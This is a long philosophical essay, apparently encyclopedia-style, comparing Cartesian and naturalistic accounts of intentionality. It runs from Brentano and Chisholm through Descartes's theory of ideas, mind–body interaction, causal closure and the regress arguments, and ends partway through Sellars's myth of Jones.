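# Cartesian and naturalistic accounts of intentionality

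## What is intentionality, and why is it hard to explain?

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. A belief that it will rain tomorrow is about tomorrow's weather. A desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate, and when someone sees a dog across the street, her perception is of the dog. Most things don't have this property. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) contrast a belief, which can be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which is about nothing.

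Philosophers disagree over where intentionality comes from. The Cartesian account, named after René Descartes (1596–1650), holds that people think by means of inner representations that stand for things by their own nature. Naturalistic accounts try to explain intentionality in terms the natural sciences already use, such as causes, biological functions and the part a state plays in reasoning. A smaller group doubts that the brain contains any states with real content, in which case there is nothing for either account to explain.

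Despite its name, intentionality has no special tie to intending. Intending to catch a train is an intentional state, but so are fearing that the train has left and remembering last week's journey.

*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of glimpsing crumpled paper blowing down the street and seeing it as a cat. The vehicle is whatever in you does the representing, presumably a pattern of brain activity. The content is what the vehicle represents, here *cat*. The target is what you are applying the representation to on this occasion, here the paper. Because the content and target do not match, you have misrepresented the paper. An attitude is the way a person holds a content. You might believe, hope or dread that there is a cat in the street, with the same content each time. Content determines what it would take for a belief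 to be true, a perception accurate or a desire satisfied.

### Three things a theory has to explain

A thought can be about something that does not exist. Children believe in Santa Claus, and chemists once held beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Dennett and Haugeland show that we cannot explain this by saying that the child's belief is about the idea of Santa in her mind. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, so the idea cannot be what she wants. Similarly, someone who believes that London is crowded has a belief about the city, not about her idea of it.

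A thought also presents its object in a particular way. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although Clark Kent is Superman. Ordinary relations don't depend on how the object is presented. If Lois is sitting next to Clark Kent, she is sitting next to Superman, whatever she thinks. The German logician Gottlob Frege concluded in 1892 that a name has a sense, a way of presenting the thing, as well as a reference, the thing it picks out. A theory that specifies only which man Lois is thinking about will give both thoughts the same content, and so have trouble explaining why she is astonished to learn that Clark Kent is Superman.

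Lois's case also involves intensionality, with an *s*, which is a feature of sentences. A sentence is intensional if swapping two names for the same thing can turn it from true to false, or if it does not imply that the thing it names exists. Belief reports are usually intensional, and some philosophers have used intensionality as a test for intentionality. It is a poor test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives counterexamples in both directions. Statements of natural law are intensional, yet a law of nature is not directed at anything. In the other direction, anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, even without knowing that Ajar was Gary's pen name. So a report of seeing can fail the test, although seeing looks like a clear case of intentionality.

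Finally, thoughts can be wrong, and many philosophers treat this possibility as essential to representation. If a mental state represents only cats, then applying it to a dog must be a mistake. Otherwise, there would be no reason to say that it represents cats rather than cats and dogs. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it does not misrepresent anything. Error is hard to explain scientifically because a description of causes and their effects does not by itself determine which effects are errors.

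### Brentano's thesis

Modern discussion of intentionality goes back to Franz Brentano (1838–1917). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* explains that he proposed six criteria in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of the natural sciences. The most famous is that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". For example, in judgement something is affirmed or denied, and in love something is loved. Brentano called this "intentional inexistence", a medieval phrase, and held that no physical phenomenon shows anything like it. What philosophers now call Brentano's thesis is the claim that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does.

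Twentieth-century readers often took Brentano's thesis to concern non-existent objects and to imply that the mind cannot be physical. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that the 1874 text supports neither reading. By "inexistence" Brentano meant that the object exists in the mental act. By "physical phenomena" he meant colours, sounds and warmth as they appear to us, and he thought that science studies only such appearances. On this view, a unicorn and a horse are both objects within an act of thinking, so the non-existence of unicorns raises no special puzzle. Textor (2017), in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*, goes further and reads the thesis as advice on what to notice in one's own experience, not as a definition of the mental.

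If the object of a thought is part of the act of thinking, then you and I can never think about the same city, because my Paris is part of my thinking and yours is part of yours. Brentano later denied that he had ever placed the object inside the act, and some scholars agree with him, but Crane holds that he changed his mind. Either way, by 1911 Brentano was writing that whoever thinks must exist but the object of the thinking need not, and that thinking of something is therefore perhaps only "quasi-relational". This term does little more than label the modern problem of how a thought can be about something that need not exist.

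### Chisholm's argument against physicalism

Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, published in 1957, gave Brentano's thesis the form in which it troubles physicalists. The argument usually credited to him is short:

1. A physical relation holds only if both its terms exist. James cannot shoot a tiger unless there is a tiger to shoot.
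2. A thought can be about something that does not exist. James can believe that there are tigers in India even if there are none.
3. So the relation between a thought and what it is about is not a physical relation.

In this form the argument proves less than it seems to. Its conclusion covers all thoughts only if aboutness is the same relation in every case, and a physicalist might say that thoughts about the sun involve a physical relation to the sun while thoughts about Santa need a different treatment. The first premise also applies beyond physics. One house cannot be larger than another unless both exist, and relations in general seem to require that the things they relate exist. An immaterial soul would then have as much trouble as a brain in being related to a unicorn. One could equally conclude that thinking is not a relation to an object, which is how Crane reads Edmund Husserl,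 Brentano's student and the founder of phenomenology.

Chisholm's own text is more careful than the three-line version. He shifted the question from thoughts to the sentences that report them, and gave three marks of an intentional sentence. For the first two, "Diogenes looked for an honest man" leaves open whether there are any honest men, and "James believes there are tigers in India" leaves open whether there are tigers there. Lois Lane illustrates the third, as does Chisholm's example of Eisenhower. In 1944 people knew that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Chisholm then restated Brentano's thesis as the claim that we can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences, but to describe believing, wanting or perceiving we need either such sentences or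 a special vocabulary that we need nowhere else.

To refute this, someone would have to translate talk of belief into non-psychological language, and he examined the most likely attempts. One starts from Rudolf Carnap's proposal that the meaning of "Hund" for Karl, a German speaker, is roughly the condition a thing must meet for Karl to be willing to call it "Hund". But if Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund", the fox meets that condition. Counting only what Karl usually does doesn't help if he has met just one fox and got it wrong, because then the fox doesn't satisfy his word for fox. We could add what Karl *believes* the animal to be, but the translation was supposed to explain belief without mentioning it.

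Another attempt to explain intentionality holds that a bell is a sign of food to a dog because it affects the dog as food would. If sharing some effects is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since any two share some effects. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog eats it. And if it must have effects that only food can have, then only food can be a sign of food.

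Chisholm thought expectation offered the best hope of explaining intentionality without using intentional terms. Perhaps Jones expects to meet his aunt at the station if he is in a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil, in some physiological sense of "fulfil". But if Jones met his aunt and took her for someone else, the state would not be fulfilled. To exclude this case, we have to add that he *takes* her to be his aunt, and "takes" is an intentional term.

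This pattern of failures is striking, but it is not a proof. Chisholm concluded only that there is "some justification" for Brentano's thesis until somebody carries out such a programme. His targets were mostly behaviourist theories of the 1940s and 1950s, and later theorists have drawn on information theory and natural selection, which he did not consider. Still, the problem of Karl's fox also arises for these later theories, where it is known as the disjunction problem. In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine accepted that intentional vocabulary cannot be translated into any other, and he drew a harsher conclusion than Chisholm. He held that we must either treat talk of belief as indispensable and give up physicalism, or keep physicalism and conclude that a science of belief has no subject matter. The naturalistic theories are attempts to avoid this choice.

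### Building unicorns from horses

The argument from non-existent objects has an obvious reply. A person can think of a unicorn without any contact with one, because the thought combines a representation of horses with a representation of horns, and horses and horns exist. The physicalist then has to explain only how the simple parts of the thought connect with real things.

Something like this is probably right for unicorns, but as a general strategy it faces three difficulties. First, it requires a line between what belongs to a concept and what people merely believe about the thing, and Quine argued that there is no principled way to draw one. For example, it is unclear whether living at the North Pole is part of the concept of Santa Claus or only something that children believe about him. Second, Saul Kripke and others pointed out that people can think about things that they describe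 wrongly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* mentions people who believe that tomatoes are vegetables rather than fruit. Their thoughts are still about tomatoes, and the false description cannot be what makes them so. Third, a simple representation might itself be empty, and it would have no parts that could explain what it is about.

Rimell (2021) takes the more drastic option of denying that anyone can think about what does not exist. This rejects the second premise, but he must then explain what a child is doing when she seems to be thinking about Santa.

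### What a naturalistic theory has to deliver

The reply about unicorns explains complex thoughts in terms of simple ones, which then need explaining themselves. Explaining what words are about raises a similar problem. A printed sentence about Napoleon's exile is physically just ink. It is about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use it to communicate them. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from other intentionality, as a map's comes from its makers and users. To avoid a regress, some intentionality must be original, meaning that it does not come from any other. Most philosophers look for original intentionality in the mind, though Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp distinction between original and derived intentionality, and John Searle defends one. Naturalistic theories mainly aim to explain original intentionality.

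A naturalistic theory of content explains what gives a state its content without using the notions of meaning, content or aboutness. It can't explain why a brain state is about cats by saying that the brain uses it to refer to cats, because referring is already a kind of aboutness. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) describes the usual standard, which is that the theory must draw an illuminating connection between content and properties that are not semantic, mental or normative. The theory must also be compatible with the supervenience of content on the physical, which means that there can be no difference in content without some physical difference somewhere. Shea does not require a strict reduction to physics, since many respectable sciences deal with properties that have no such reduction.

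Naturalistic theories can't appeal to normative properties, which makes error especially hard to explain. They have to derive the distinction between correct and incorrect representation from facts about what happens, and David Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Defenders of these theories often answer that calling a representation incorrect need not imply that anything ought to be otherwise. Perhaps calling a belief false just describes it, as calling a heart defective does.

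The crumpled paper helps to separate three questions that are easy to run together:

- **Status:** what makes the state in your brain a representation at all, when most states of most things represent nothing?
- **Target:** what makes the paper, and not the lamp post beside it, the thing you were representing on that occasion?
- **Content:** why does the state represent cats, so that applying it to paper is a mistake?

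There is also the question of what makes a state a belief rather than a desire. On a popular view, a state's functional role, its pattern of causes and effects, determines which attitude it is, while something else determines its content. The philosopher Schwarz doubts that attitude and content can be separated so neatly. The main dispute is about content. Schulte's *Mental Content* (2023) counts causal, informational, teleological and structuralist theories among the current contenders, along with theories that start from conscious experience. On Descartes's much older theory, an idea of a cat needs nothing outside itself to be an idea of a cat.

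## What is the Cartesian picture of thought?

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes looks for something he cannot doubt. By the start of the Third Meditation, he is certain that he exists and has various thoughts, but not that there is an earth or a sky. He has to proceed from the thoughts themselves, so he asks what they are and where they come from. He never published a separate theory of ideas, so scholars piece one together from this book, his replies to its critics and his letters.

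### Ideas as acts and as representations

For Descartes, a mind is a substance whose nature is to think, and an idea is a mode of thinking, or a particular way in which a mind thinks. Shape is likewise a mode of a body. A ball's roundness is a way for the ball to take up space, and it can't exist without the ball, just as an idea can't exist without a mind to think it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Theory of Ideas* contrasts this with Plato's view that ideas are the most real things, and that a man such as Socrates represents the idea of man. For Descartes, ideas are among the least real things, and they represent other things.

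Descartes describes ideas as being "as it were" images of things, but he does not mean that they are pictures in the head. The idea of God represents something without shape or colour, and the idea of cold doesn't look like anything. Other thoughts add something to an idea. When someone fears a lion, an idea represents the lion and the fear is added to it, much as later philosophers distinguish a state's content from the attitude a person takes to it. Strictly speaking, an idea considered in itself can't be false, because someone who imagines a chimera really is imagining one, just as someone who imagines a goat is. Mistakes arise in judgement, above all when people judge that their ideas resemble things outside the mind.

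Every idea has formal reality because it exists as an act of thought, and objective reality because it represents something. This use of "objective" is nearly the opposite of the modern one. The idea of Pegasus has objective reality because it represents a winged horse, even though Pegasus does not exist and so has no formal reality.

Both kinds of reality come in three levels, ordered by dependence. Modes are at the bottom because they depend on substances. Finite substances, such as minds and bodies, come next because they depend only on God. God, an infinite substance, is at the top because God depends on nothing. As acts of thought, the ideas of the sun, Pegasus and God are all on the bottom level, since each is a mode of somebody's mind. Their objective reality depends on what they represent. The ideas of the sun and Pegasus have the middle level, because the sun is a finite substance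 and a winged horse would be one if it existed. Only the idea of God has the highest level.

These levels of objective reality are too coarse to settle what an idea is about. Nolan (1997), in *The Ontological Status of Cartesian Natures*, points out that the ideas of the sun and the moon have the same level, and that we tell them apart by their objects. Modern theories of content mostly try to explain this difference in objects. Descartes was interested in the levels because he wanted to prove that God exists.

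### Where the contents come from

Descartes thought it obvious that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, because otherwise something would come from nothing. He applied this to what ideas represent as well as to their existence, and he concluded that the cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality.

The theologian Caterus, who wrote the first set of objections to the *Meditations*, replied that something that exists only in thought needs no cause. Descartes answered by imagining a person who has an idea of an intricate machine. We can reasonably ask why the idea contains this design and not another, and saying that the machine exists only in thought doesn't answer the question. The explanation may be that the person has seen such a machine, has studied mechanics or is unusually inventive.

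This is a good reply to Caterus, because the content of an idea does seem to need explaining. But it does little to support the principle about levels. An inventor can account for a machine's design without being a machine. Descartes allows for this by saying that a cause may contain what is in its effect "eminently", meaning in some higher form. This makes it hard to say which causes the principle rules out.

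The principle gives different results for the three examples:

- **Pegasus:** the mind can put this idea together from ideas of a horse and a bird. Descartes says that such a series can't go back forever, and must end in a first idea whose cause really has what the idea represents.
- **The sun:** Descartes is a finite substance himself, so for all the principle shows, he could be the source of this idea.
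- **God:** a finite mind doesn't have enough reality to produce an idea with infinite objective reality. Descartes concludes that an infinite being must exist and must have caused the idea.

Descartes considered two ways he might have produced the idea of God on his own. First, he might have formed it by negating the limits of finite things, as we understand darkness by negating light. He replied that he could not recognise his own shortcomings without already having an idea of something more perfect to compare himself with. Second, he might have God's perfections potentially, since his knowledge keeps growing. He rejected this too, because knowledge that can always grow further is never actually infinite.

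Descartes also noticed that he had two ideas of the sun, one from the senses, in which it is very small, and one from astronomy, in which it is several times larger than the earth. He concluded that an idea can come from a thing without being much like it. This also raises the question of why the first idea is an idea of the sun at all, if the sun is nothing like that. In their *Introduction* to a 2026 volume on Cartesian philosophy of mind, Lähteenmäki, Marrama and Sinokki report that Descartes's historical followers did not hold the view people often call Cartesian. On that view, an idea is about its object by resembling it, as a description picks out whatever fits it.

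### The deceiving demon

In the First Meditation, Descartes observes that he has often dreamed he was sitting by the fire when he was in bed. He first suggests that even dreams must be made up of real things. Painters who invent sirens and satyrs combine the parts of real animals, and a painter who invented something wholly new would still need real colours. Perhaps, then, simple things such as shape and number must be real even if hands and heads are not. The modern reply about unicorns similarly explains the thought of an unreal thing in terms of real components.

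Descartes then doubts even this, because an all-powerful God could have arranged for there to be no earth, sky, shape or place, while everything appeared to Descartes exactly as it does now. Since God is supposed to be good, Descartes instead imagines a supremely powerful and cunning evil spirit devoted to deceiving him.

The demon story is usually read as a problem about knowledge, but it also makes an assumption about the content of thoughts. Suppose Descartes believes that he is sitting by a fire, and the demon is deceiving him. His belief can be false only if it is still about sitting by a fire. If, with no world outside him, his "fire" thoughts were instead about something the demon was doing, he might not be mistaken. So to be as badly deceived as he fears, he must be able to have exactly the thoughts he has now without an outside world. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, in a 1980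 paper reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, credits Descartes with arguing that in an important sense "how the world is makes no difference to one's mental states".

This is hard to fit with the causal principle, which says that what an idea represents must come from somewhere. The conflict is milder than it looks for ideas of bodies, because Descartes says in the Third Meditation that shape and motion might be in him eminently, so he could have those ideas even if there were no bodies. But if his proof of God's existence works, he could not have his idea of God if only he and the demon existed.

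One can also distinguish the cause of an idea's content from what having that content consists in. A piece of paper may be triangular because someone cut it with scissors, but it would be just as triangular if someone had torn it into that shape. If content is like this, something outside the mind can cause an idea to have its content without being part of what having that content consists in.

Some scholars find a stronger principle in Descartes, on which the demon's victim would have no idea of body if no bodies had ever existed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a primary idea (one that does not get its content from other ideas) represents an object only if the idea's objective reality originates in the object's formal reality. The encyclopedia compares the idea to an image of Socrates in a mirror. The image depends on the mirror for its existence, but it is an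 image of Socrates because it comes from him. Scholars disagree about how to state the principle.

The order of Descartes's argument may explain some of the difficulty. When he introduces the demon, he has not yet argued for any principle about causes, and he is asking only what might be true for all he knows. By the Sixth Meditation, he has concluded that God is not a deceiver and that bodies exist and cause his ideas of them. So he may have regarded the demon's world as something he could not yet rule out, rather than as a way things could really have been.

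### Is the sun in the mind or in the sky?

Descartes told Caterus that "the idea of the sun is the sun itself existing in the intellect". The sun exists there objectively, in the way that objects normally exist in the intellect, and not formally, as it does in the sky. Scholars still disagree about what he meant.

On the representationalist reading, the mind is immediately aware only of mental objects. A person thinking about the sun is aware of an inner sun, which stands for the one in the sky. Descartes gave good evidence for this reading when he told Thomas Hobbes that he used "idea" for whatever the mind immediately perceives. Whiting (2024) observes that remarks like this might seem to commit Descartes to indirect realism, the view that we perceive outside things only by perceiving something else. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid criticised him on this point. The standard worry is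 that ideas would form a veil between us and the world, as the French critic Simon Foucher argued in the seventeenth century.

The direct realist reading holds that the idea of the sun is an act of the mind directed at the sun in the sky, with nothing in between. Its supporters can point to the preface of the *Meditations*, where Descartes says that "idea" can mean either an operation of the intellect or the thing represented by that operation. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian and follower of Descartes, used the word in the first sense when arguing against Nicolas Malebranche, who held that the ideas we perceive are in God. Arnauld argued that such intermediaries do not explain how we perceive things, and that we don't need them because perceiving a thing is already representing it. Their debate lasted some twenty years and filled thousands of pages, according to *The Veil of Cartesian Ideas*.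 In *Arnauld's Theory of Perception*, Steven Nadler argues that Arnauld was a direct realist and that his use of "idea" often follows Descartes's own.

Thoughts about Pegasus pose a problem for direct realists. Since Pegasus does not exist outside the mind, they say that a thought about him is directed at an object the mind has made up. A thought about the sun then has a star as its object, while a thought about Pegasus has something mental. So if the demon had removed the sun, Descartes's thought would have had a different kind of object, although he would have noticed nothing. The representationalist reading avoids this problem because the inner sun would still exist without the real one. But it has to explain how the inner sun represents the real one, since a thought about the sun, like the wish for a two-ton diamond, is not normally about an idea.

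Several scholars look for a position between the two. Paul Hoffman proposed in 2002 that one sun exists in two ways, in the sky and in the mind. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that only ideas have objective reality for Descartes, so the sun itself would have to be an idea, and ideas can't exist outside minds. Sinokki and Lähteenmäki (2026), in *Representation and objective reality*, argue that Descartes gave ideas two functions, uniting the mind with its object and giving the mind access to it. Descartes's early followers also disagreed about objective reality, and Lähteenmäki and colleagues note that most were sceptical of the notion.

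### The five Cartesian claims

When philosophers today call a view Cartesian, they often have in mind something broader than any of this. Conant (2025), in *Resolute Disjunctivism*, quotes John McDowell's account of a "fully Cartesian picture", in which the inner life takes place in an autonomous realm that is "transparent to the introspective awareness of its subject". *Externalism* (2003) compares the Cartesian conception of the mind to a rope whose strands support one another. For thought and its content, we can separate five strands:

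1. Inner representation: we think by means of inner representations.
2. Intrinsic content: these representations stand for things by their own nature.
3. Independence: their content does not depend on the thinker's surroundings.
4. Transparency: the thinker knows their content directly.
5. Immateriality: the thinker is not physical.

The claim that content is intrinsic supports the claim that it is independent of anything outside the thinker. If a representation has its content by its own nature, moving the thinker to different surroundings should not change that content. But independence does not imply that content is intrinsic, because an inner state might get its content from its connections with other inner states. Its content would then depend on nothing outside the thinker, but the state would not have that content by its own nature.

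Later philosophers have accepted some of the claims and rejected others. Fodor defended inner representations as part of a physicalist theory. John Searle holds that the biology of the brain gives mental states intrinsic content. Phenomenal intentionality theorists hold that some mental states are about things because of what it is like to be in them. They usually add that this does not depend on the thinker's surroundings. Tyler Burge is best known for arguing that content depends on the surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* still describes him as a modest dualist, who denies that minds are identical with bodies but does not accept the substance dualism usually attributed to Descartes.

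| | Keeps | Does without |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor in 1980 | Inner representation; independence, as a working rule for psychology | Immateriality; any appeal to transparency |
| Searle | Intrinsic content | Immateriality |
| Phenomenal intentionality theorists | Independence, usually | Immateriality, in many versions |
| Burge | Inner representation; a modest form of immateriality | Independence |

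Descartes's texts support the five claims to different degrees. He clearly accepted immateriality, although he did not think that "I think, therefore I am" was enough to prove it. In the Second Meditation he says he does not yet know whether he is distinct from his body. He later argues that mind and body are distinct because he can fully understand a thinking thing without a body and a body without thought. This left him with the problem of explaining how an immaterial mind could move a body.

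Descartes is almost as clear about inner representation. In a letter of 1642 he wrote that he could know nothing outside himself except by means of his ideas. Direct realists can accept this, as long as the representations are acts of thinking and not objects we look at.

The claim that ideas have intrinsic content also has strong support, since Descartes says that ideas have objective reality by their nature, and Nolan describes them as intrinsically representational. But these descriptions may mean only that every idea represents something by its nature. It is less clear that an idea's nature alone determines what it represents, especially if the stronger causal principle is right.

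Descartes tells Caterus that there can be nothing in him of which he is "in no way aware". This transparency is limited, because he can be aware of an idea without knowing what it represents. He admits that his ideas of heat and cold are so obscure that he can't tell from them whether cold is a real quality or only the absence of heat. If cold is only an absence, his idea of it represents an absence as if it were something real.

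The evidence for independence is the most disputed. The demon story seems to require it, while the stronger causal principle would rule it out for our most basic ideas. In two papers, Burge weighs the evidence on whether Descartes rejected independence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Descartes as "arguably" sharing Burge's view.

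## Why do materialists reject the Cartesian picture?

Materialism, which most philosophers now call physicalism, directly contradicts only one of the five Cartesian claims, that the thinker is not physical. Many materialists have also attacked other parts of the picture, although some, like Fodor, kept inner representations. The oldest materialist objection concerns how an immaterial thinker could move a body.

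### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how the soul, if it is only a thinking substance, can make the body act. Descartes believed that the soul affects the animal spirits, a very fine matter that flows through the nerves. Elisabeth could not see how. As she understood it, the way a thing moves depends on how something pushes it, and on the surface and shape of whatever does the pushing. Her objection to immateriality comes to this:

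1. A thing can move a body only by pushing against it.
2. Pushing requires contact, and only something that takes up space can touch a body.
3. The soul does not take up space.
4. So the soul cannot move a body.

Descartes answered that we have separate basic notions of the body, the soul and their union, and that we go wrong when we use one to explain what belongs to another. He compared the soul with weight. Some philosophers thought of a rock's weight as a real thing, distinct from the rock, that carries it downwards. They had no trouble conceiving how it did this, even though they did not imagine its surface pressing against the rock. Descartes rejected this theory, but he thought people found it easy to accept because they were misapplying a notion meant for conceiving how the soul moves the body.

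In her next letter (in Jonathan Bennett's 2017 edition of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*), Elisabeth objected that a false theory of weight can't show that anything immaterial ever moves a body. She said she would find it easier to grant that the soul has matter and extension. She also wondered why a soul that can exist without a body should lose its ability to reason because of some bodily vapour. Descartes replied that ordinary life teaches us about the union of soul and body better than philosophy does, and that the human mind can't clearly conceive them as two things and as one thing at the same time. This may be true to experience, but it doesn't explain how the soul moves anything. His proposal that soul and body interact at the pineal gland in the brain doesn't explain it either, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points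 out that a soul with no location can't be in the pineal gland.

Newton's physics soon removed the scientific support for Elisabeth's first premise, which helped Descartes's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), this physics put no limit on the kinds of force that might exist, and early Newtonians readily included mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism.

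If souls have no location, it is still hard to explain why each of two exactly similar souls moves its own body and not the other's. For physical causes, location can explain such pairings, since a key turns the lock it is in. A dualist might reply that each soul has a power to affect one particular body, but this would be like a key that can open one lock and not an exact copy of it.

### Physical effects and physical causes

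Modern materialists usually reject the Cartesian picture on grounds other than contact or location. Some have appealed to the conservation of energy, which physicists accepted in the mid-nineteenth century. If a soul moved an arm, it would seem to add energy to the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that this argument is weaker than it looks because conservation laws don't determine what kinds of energy there are, so a mental kind could exist and obey them. The British philosopher C. D. Broad also suggested in 1925 that a soul might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the amount.

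The more popular argument needs a stronger principle, often called the completeness of the physical. David Papineau's version, which *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out, runs roughly as follows:

1. Thoughts have physical effects, such as the movements of our arms.
2. Every physical effect has a complete physical cause, one that is sufficient for it or fixes its chances.
3. The physical effects of thoughts do not regularly have two independent causes, each of which would have been enough.
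4. So thoughts are physical.

Suppose a woman picks up her umbrella because she believes it is going to rain. Her arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier activity in her brain. If the second premise is true, these physical causes are sufficient to move her arm, so an immaterial belief would either do nothing or be a redundant cause. This is awkward for any account of intentionality, because we normally explain what she does by what her belief is about.

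Dualists have challenged all three premises. Some reject the first and say that the brain causes mental events, which cause nothing themselves. Leibniz held that mind and body run in parallel without affecting each other, like two clocks that God has set to chime together. On either view, believing that it will rain never causes anyone to pick up an umbrella.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and the main evidence for it comes from physiology. Twentieth-century researchers studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that seemed to need forces unknown outside living bodies. Quantum mechanics may leave some events undetermined, but this doesn't obviously help the dualist, because if earlier physical events fix the chances, an immaterial thought can't change them. Lynne Rudder Baker, who was not a Cartesian dualist, argued that if completeness conflicts with our practice of explaining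 actions by beliefs, we should give up completeness. E. J. Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argues that some forms of dualism in which mind and body interact are compatible with even the strongest plausible versions of the completeness principle.

I think the third premise is the one a dualist has most reason to question.

It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a brain and a soul independently produced the same movement every time someone acted, but dualists can deny that the two causes are independent. Lowe describes a model in which mental and physical causes depend on each other systematically. Many physicalists also accept two causes, in a sense. They hold that different brains, or a brain and an android, could think about the square root of two in physically different ways, so the property of having that thought is not identical with any one physical property.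 They consider the duplication harmless because the thought is nothing over and above the physical state that realises it on each occasion.

The dispute is then over whether two distinct causes that always occur together are as unproblematic as a cause and the physical state that realises it. Even some physicalists doubt the argument: *Explaining Causal Closure* defends physicalism but concludes that reductive physicalists can't use a causal argument against dualism. Still, the evidence from physiology leaves the dualist in a weak position, because if bodily movements already have sufficient physical causes, they give us no reason to believe in an immaterial cause, even though one might be possible.

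None of this counts against inner representation, or against intrinsic content of the kind that Searle attributes to the brain.

### Who reads the inner representation?

In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933–34, Ludwig Wittgenstein questions the idea that thinking of something consists in looking at an inner representation of it. He considers someone who is ordered to fetch a red flower. She might carry a red image in her mind and compare it with the flowers. But if she were ordered to imagine a red patch, she would hardly need to imagine one first, as a sample, to know what to imagine. If she can understand this order without a sample, she may not need one to understand the order about the flower.

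We can turn the example into a general argument:

1. Suppose that understanding something always consists in inspecting an inner item that gives its meaning.
2. Inspecting the item helps only if the person understands what the item means.
3. By the first premise, she must then inspect another item to understand that one, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of inspections, yet people do understand things.
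5. So understanding does not always consist in inspecting an inner item.

Wittgenstein supports the second premise with a picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick. The picture might look the same if he were sliding downhill in that position. Adding another picture to explain the first won't help, because someone could misunderstand that one too.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument against the theory that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. A chess player can consult rules stupidly, by thinking of one that doesn't suit the position. If consulting a rule intelligently required consulting another rule first, she would never move a piece. Philosophers often express the same worry in terms of a homunculus, or "little man". If a theory explains seeing by saying that the brain displays a picture on an inner screen,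 someone has to watch the screen, and we still have to explain how he sees.

The regress is a serious problem for the claim that thinkers have inner representations if those representations are objects the thinker inspects, but not if thinking consists in having a representation, as Arnauld held.

Materialists who believe in inner representations reply that the regress is endless only if every inner reader needs the same ability as the whole person. Fodor in the 1960s and Dennett in the 1970s argued that we can divide the reader into simpler readers, and divide those again, until each is simple enough for a machine to do its work.

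A machine that adds 27 and 15 might have one part that works through the columns in order and another that adds single digits and passes on any carry. Neither part can add large numbers by itself. The part that adds digits is made of circuits, one of which might put out a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. We can explain what that circuit does by its electrical properties, without supposing that it, or a little man inside it, understands anything.

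The example of a calculating machine shows how a physical system could use representations without an inner reader, but it doesn't show why the machine's states represent numbers. They do so because engineers designed the machine to do arithmetic and users interpret its output, so its intentionality is derived. Nobody gave our brain states their content in this way, so a materialist who explains the mind on this model still needs a naturalistic theory of content.

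A Cartesian can stop the regress by denying the second premise and saying that some items represent by their own nature, without interpretation. Laird Addis (2005), in *The Necessity and Nature of Mental Content*, calls such an item a natural sign, a term he takes from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Smoke is not a natural sign in his sense, because it indicates fire only through a causal connection. A drawing of the old man needs interpretation because ink on paper has no content of its own. But someone who imagines him climbing doesn't have to work out whether the man she imagines is climbing or sliding.

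This is an effective reply to the regress, but it assumes an item with the property we wanted to explain. Every explanation has to stop somewhere, but we would like some reason to think that natural signs exist. Addis offers one. If you imagine that Mars has just exploded, you are certain that you are imagining this about Mars and not about Jupiter. He argues that the best explanation of your certainty is that you are directly acquainted with a property of yourself that, by its nature, points to Mars exploding.

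Not everyone finds such a property when they look for it. The British philosopher G. E. Moore thought in 1910 that there must be some internal difference between being conscious of one thing and being conscious of another, but admitted he could not find one. Wilfrid Sellars gave an account of how we know what we are thinking that does not require us to find anything by looking inwards.

### The story of Jones

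In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagines a community of people who have no concept of a thought. He calls their language Rylean, after Ryle. They can describe public objects and one another's behaviour, and they can say what would happen if things were different. Sellars then supposes that they learn to talk about the meaning and truth of what people say, and to explain what they observe by positing things they can't observe, as we explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules.

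One member of the community, a genius named Jones, notices that people behave intelligently even when they aren't speaking. He proposes that their behaviour comes from inner episodes that resemble speech, which he calls thoughts, and that talking out loud is the last stage of a process that begins with them. Since he models thoughts on speech, and speech is about things, thoughts are about things too. Like any scientific model, this one has limits, and Jones does not suppose that people have a hidden tongue wagging in their heads or that thoughts make any sound.

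Jones teaches his theory to the others. At first, Tom infers what Dick is thinking from Dick's behaviour, and Dick can make the same inference about himself. Then Jones trains Dick to say what he is thinking without observing his own behaviour. He applauds when Dick's report fits the behavioural evidence and frowns when it doesn't. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts directly. *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible*, a dialogue by Triplett and deVries, compares him with a Renaissance astronomer who learns to see the moons of Jupiter in his telescope without repeating Galileo's reasoning.

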